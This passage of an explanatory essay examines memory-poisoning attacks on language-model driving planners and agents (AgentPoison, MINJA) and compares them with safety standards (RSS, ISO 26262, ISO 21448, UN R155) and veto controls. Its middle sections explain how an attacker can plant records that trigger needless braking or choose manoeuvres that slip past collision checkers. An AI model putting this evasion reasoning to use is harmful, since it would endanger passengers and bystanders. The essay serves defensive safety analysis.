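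Nobody reviews each of a planner's actions either. DiLu decides once per simulated second, so half an hour of driving would take 1,800 decisions. The head of autonomous-driving research at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto says in 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* that the company runs its driving model about ten times per second. At that rate, the model would run about 18,000 times in half an hour. A supervising driver can take over, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

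There is also little time to correct an error. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car covers 37.5 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might need to react. The consistency checks that Song and colleagues ran with GPT-4 took far longer than 1.5 seconds.

Each action also changes the next scene. If a car slows for no reason, the gaps around it change and other drivers may cut in. The planner then searches its memory using a situation that its own mistake created. AgentPoison's open-loop test could not show this feedback. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, compares such tests to stepping into a video replay. The feedback can also help, because a planner that retrieves better records a second later may correct its error in time.

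Errors in vehicles and robots can endanger many people who never agreed to the risk. The user of an assistant can usually read its saved memories or turn them off, but a cyclist beside a self-driving car can do neither and may not know that the car has a memory.

Finally, a shared store can repeat one error across a fleet. Cars that share software or data can fail together, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in Wuhan in spring 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a system malfunction and did not indicate that memory or an attack was involved. A poisoned record would probably be harder to detect, because only cars that met a matching scene would retrieve it. The failures would occur on different days in different places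 and might look unrelated.

### Why stopping is not always safe

AgentPoison's target action was a sudden stop, and how safe that is depends on the traffic behind the car.

Suppose that two cars travel at 25 m/s, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² without cause. It stops after $25^2/(2 \times 8) = 39.1$ metres. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, having covered 37.5 metres, and then brakes at 6 m/s², which takes another $25^2/(2 \times 6) = 52.1$ metres. To avoid a collision, the cars need a gap of

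$$37.5 + 52.1 - 39.1 = 50.5 \text{ m}$$

which is about two seconds of travel. If the gap is only one second, or 25 metres, the rear car hits the front one at a closing speed of about 14 m/s (52 km/h).

This calculation is a simple case of a rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They start from five common-sense rules:

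- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$ is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

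Here $\rho$ is the response time, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the rear car's maximum possible acceleration during that time, $b_{\text{rear}}$ is its minimum braking deceleration afterwards, and $b_{\text{front}}$ is the front car's maximum possible braking deceleration. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The example above sets $a_{\text{accel}}$ to zero. If the rear car were accelerating at 2 m/s² when the front car braked, the safe gap would grow to 66 metres.

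A car that is closer than $d_{\min}$ must respond within time $\rho$ by braking at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap, and the response brings the car to another safe gap or a standstill without a collision.

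The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\text{front}}$. Without that assumption, the planner would have to treat every car ahead as able to stop instantly, which raises the gap in the example to 89.6 metres. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that RSS distances are already conservative, because they allow for a reaction delay and fairly weak braking by the car behind.

Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* relates the formula to the "two-second rule" that human drivers use. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that a fixed rule can be too cautious or too optimistic. If worn brakes limited the rear car in the example to 5 m/s², it would need 60.9 metres. Slopes, bends, ice and sensor errors also change the result, and a car can rarely determine these values exactly.

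They also found a flaw in the original formula, which compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose the front car brakes gently to a stop at 3 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², as before. The rear car needs less distance to stop, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the cars would collide before stopping unless they started at least 6.75 metres apart. The corrected formula covers this case.

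The first rule makes the driver behind responsible for avoiding a collision. A planner that brakes hard when the road ahead is empty does not violate this rule, even if another car hits the vehicle from behind. RSS was designed to keep a car from causing accidents by careless driving, and it gives little protection against a false reason to stop that an attacker has planted.

Records of needless braking show that the risk depends heavily on how hard the car brakes. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, investigated unexpected slowing in Tesla cars that were controlling their own speed. It counted 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars and identified no collisions. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. By the reasoning above, losing 20 mph (9 m/s) requires a gap of about 7 metres if it takes three seconds and about 16 metres if it takes one, far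 less than a full emergency stop requires. Drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody would do in a driverless car.

Harder braking by automatic emergency systems has a worse record. In a 2024 investigation of such systems in two Honda models, NHTSA listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to braking without cause. Hyundai warned in *Recall Campaign 302* (2026) that cars following closely might run into vehicles whose emergency system braked too early. Consumer Reports lists 376 reports for that recall, including four cars struck from behind, and four injuries. These figures show that a system built to prevent collisions can contribute to them, but they come from complaints, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a needless stop leads to a crash.

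### Rating the hazard

Car engineers compare such errors using ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, which rates a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure could cause harm. E4 covers situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how well the people involved can still avoid the harm. C3 means that fewer than nine in ten could avoid it.

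The three ratings determine how strictly engineers must develop and test the function. If none of them is zero, the level in the standard's table depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. An assessor might rate needless full braking on a motorway at S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. If an attentive driver could override the brakes, the controllability rating might improve to C2, which would lower the result to level C.

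The standard applies only to road vehicles, but its three questions also help to compare false memories elsewhere.

| | Chat assistant recommends a planted company | Hospital agent answers with another patient's data | Driverless car brakes hard on a motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually a small loss of money | Possibly fatal, if a doctor acts on it | Possibly fatal |
| Exposure | When the user asks about that kind of product | When a doctor asks about that patient | Whenever another car follows closely |
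| Controllability | High, because the user can check before paying | Moderate, because the doctor has time but may not notice | Low, because the driver behind has a second or two |

The exposure rating is based on how often dangerous situations usually arise, so it is unreliable when an attacker chooses the situation by planting a record with a trigger. For example, the rare scene with a red car in the BALD tests would get a misleadingly low rating.

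ISO 26262 also barely covers bad decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that it deals with hardware failures and software bugs, and that a vehicle with neither can still crash because its driving logic is unsafe. A planner that works as designed but retrieves and follows a false record has not malfunctioned in this sense.

### How much harm software agents can do

The difference between vehicles and office software is easy to overstate, because errors in office software can also harm bystanders, such as hospital patients. An agent with access to a hospital's database could delete patient records, and a backup would not help a patient whom doctors treated while the records were missing. MINJA made an agent retrieve the wrong patient's data, and Radware altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading advice.

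In some ways the hospital error is worse. People notice a crash at once and investigate it, whereas a false medical record can stay in use for months and be copied into new notes. An agent that many doctors share could repeat the error for each of them, just as a fleet could repeat an error in each vehicle. Software agents can also delete thousands of files before anyone looks.

Most of the reasons given for treating vehicles as a special case therefore apply to some software agents too. The biggest remaining difference is how long the system can wait before acting. A hospital can make its agent wait for approval before deleting anything, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment until the next day. Those delays do little harm compared with the damage they may prevent. A car moving at 25 m/s cannot wait for approval, because doing nothing in the meantime can also cause harm.

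However, a vehicle can have controls that many office agents lack. An office agent's tool calls often take effect immediately, with whatever permissions the agent has. In a well-designed car, the planner only proposes a path, and separate software can reject that path before any command reaches the brakes or steering. An attacker who controls the planner's memory must also get the resulting plan past that software.

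### Controls that can veto a plan

One such control is a collision checker like Agent-Driver's, which compares each path with the obstacles the car has detected. The checker removed only about a third of the colliding paths in an open-loop test.

Rule-based limits can cap a plan's speed, acceleration and steering, or enforce a following distance such as $d_{\min}$, regardless of how the planner produced the plan. Koopman and his co-authors reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye used RSS in their test fleet of fully automated vehicles, and argued that a safety envelope of this kind can protect a car even if engineers have not fully validated its planner.

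Waymo combines both kinds of check. A separate onboard layer checks every path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and blocks any path that violates them or risks a collision. This layer is partly based on AI, so it is not a small, fixed program.

*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. They had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities, across three categories: crashes that deployed an airbag, caused an injury or caused a serious injury. These are Waymo's own figures, and they show that a car with a language model among its parts can be much safer than a human driver. Because they cover the whole system, they do not show how many crashes the checking layer prevented.

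A fallback controller is a simpler program that takes over when the main planner fails or the checker keeps rejecting its plans. It typically slows the car to a stop. That avoids the worst outcomes, but the car may stop somewhere dangerous. In Wuhan, some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The fallback also gives attackers a way to stop the car. If poisoned records lead to one rejected plan after another, the car may halt even though every safety function worked as designed.

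These controls work best when they fail independently of the planner. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 plans, and a checker misses one dangerous path in 100. If these failures are unrelated, one plan in 10 million is both dangerous and undetected. But if 5% of the dangerous paths come from a perception error that also blinds the checker, the checker misses all of those and 1% of the rest, so about six dangerous plans in 10 million go undetected.

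A checker should do better against false memories than against false perception. A planted record misleads the planner but doesn't change the checker's sensor data, so the checker can still detect a lorry that the record causes the planner to ignore. An attacker who hides the lorry from the sensors defeats both the planner and the checker. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors recommend that at least two independent systems sense every object, and Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

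An attacker who can only change memory would therefore choose a manoeuvre that passes the checks, such as a needless stop, a wrong turn, or driving so slowly that others overtake dangerously. Robots can also do harm without a collision. In one of the simulated household tests in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, the attacker's goal was to have a knife placed on a bed, which a collision checker would not flag.

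A checker could also reject hard braking when the sensors detect no obstacle, but that would be dangerous whenever the planner had detected something the checker missed. A compromise is to limit braking to about 3 m/s² unless a separate sensor confirms an obstacle. In the two-car example, this would cut the required gap from 50.5 metres to about 7. However, if the obstacle is real and the confirmation never comes, the car would need 104 metres to stop instead of 39.

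### What language models do in cars on the road

Carmakers and robotaxi companies have begun to use language models in production vehicles, but the models' role varies. The three companies below do not represent the whole industry.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and its own driving data. In rare situations, such as when a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is technically free, the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A faster component combines the sensor data for immediate reactions, and another part of the system uses the output of both to produce the car's path. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

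By August 2026, Waymo called the language model's contribution "hints". It judged such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning to drive alone. Its vice president of onboard software told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, or produce false information (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

Neither of Waymo's accounts describes a car searching a store of past drives while on the road. But the company compares its detailed maps to a mental memory and updates them continuously, so false map data could mislead a car in a similar way. Waymo treats the map as one input alongside the sensors, which gives the car a chance to detect a conflict between the two.

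Waymo's cars learn from experience through a slower process. Software called the Critic flags poor driving, and engineers use improved versions of those moments as training data. The company tests the retrained system in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. An attacker would have to poison the training data, and the retrained system would have to pass those tests before the false lesson reached a car.

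Li Auto's system comes closer to having the kind of memory that researchers have attacked. It assists a human driver, who remains responsible. An earlier version, in more than 400,000 cars by March 2025 according to NVIDIA's *VLA* (2025), paired a fast driving model with a separate vision-language model. Li Auto (2025) told its investors that the newer version combines spatial, language and behavioural abilities in a single model. The company's press release, published by Automotive World as *Li Auto Inc. launches Li i8, a six-seat battery electric family SUV*, lists memory among the model's capabilities.

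Trade reports describe some of what this memory holds. The model can set a speed for a stretch of road "based on past memories", for instance because the driver chose 80 km/h there before. It also memorises the layout of car parks, according to 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025). Li Auto began sending a second version of the model to nearly one million users in September 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026).

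A stored preference of this kind affects driving, so a false one could, for example, raise the speed on a dangerous bend. But none of these documents explains how the car stores or retrieves its memories. A saved speed for one road is also much simpler than Agent-Driver's records of whole scenes and paths, and software can easily check it against the speed limit.

The same cars contain a second agent, Li Auto's voice assistant, which resembles the assistants attacked in earlier studies. It remembers individual family members, uses apps on its own and can operate nearly all cabin functions, including the windscreen wipers. The assistant has no part in steering, and a false memory in it would mostly cause annoyance, but one that stopped the wipers in heavy rain would be a safety problem.

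XPENG, another Chinese carmaker, says its second-generation model goes directly from images to actions and no longer translates the scene into words first. The company planned to begin sending it to users in March 2026, according to Monika's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. An attacker would have no obvious place to insert a written experience record in a planner without a text stage, but the planner could still learn harmful behaviour from poisoned training data.

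Cui, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, tested a language model with a memory in real vehicles. The system turns spoken requests into control code and learns a driver's preferences from earlier feedback. So the design is feasible outside a simulator, but among Waymo, Li Auto and XPENG, only Li Auto describes stored personal experience that influences how the car drives.

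### What UN Regulation 155 and ISO 21448 require

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity rules for vehicles and has applied to all new cars registered in the European Union since July 2024. Its general duties cover experience stores, although it does not mention them. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, reduce them, and keep the assessment up to date. They must also manage risks from suppliers, watch for and respond to attacks on cars already in use, and report to the authorities at least once a year.

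The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on the manufacturer's servers, abuse of software updates, and changes to data held in the vehicle. These match three of the ways an attacker can reach a vehicle's memory: through a shared fleet store, through a compromised update, or by editing it directly. A manufacturer with a shared fleet store would therefore have to show who can write to it and how the car detects tampering. The duty to manage suppliers would cover a purchased dataset of drives. The regulation gives no method for judging whether an authentic record contains good driving advice.

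ISO 21448, a voluntary standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a sensor that performs poorly in low sun or a planner that misjudges an unusual scene. Manufacturers who follow it must identify such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, improve the design and test it, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and continue to monitor the cars after release. Koopman and colleagues describe the underlying idea as four groups of scenarios: known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. The aim is to enlarge the known safe group and find as many unsafe scenarios as possible.

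A genuine record of a harmless drive that misleads the planner at a misread sign fits ISO 21448 well. A poisoned record does not, because the standard leaves cybersecurity threats to other rules. Staged scenes fall between the two, because the attacker intends harm but the records are genuine. A manufacturer that assigns ISO 21448 and cybersecurity to separate teams could easily miss this case.

Test results are also weaker evidence of safety when a planner's memory grows during use. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors calculate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours through test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would require repeating the test. Jia and Li's experiments showed that new records in memory can also change a planner's decisions.

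A manufacturer could freeze the memory store, test the planner with those records and release both together, much as Waymo does with a retrained model. The car would then learn more slowly, and a useful correction might take weeks to arrive. If the car instead saved records after every drive, as DiLu does, it would soon be running a combination of software and memory that nobody had tested.
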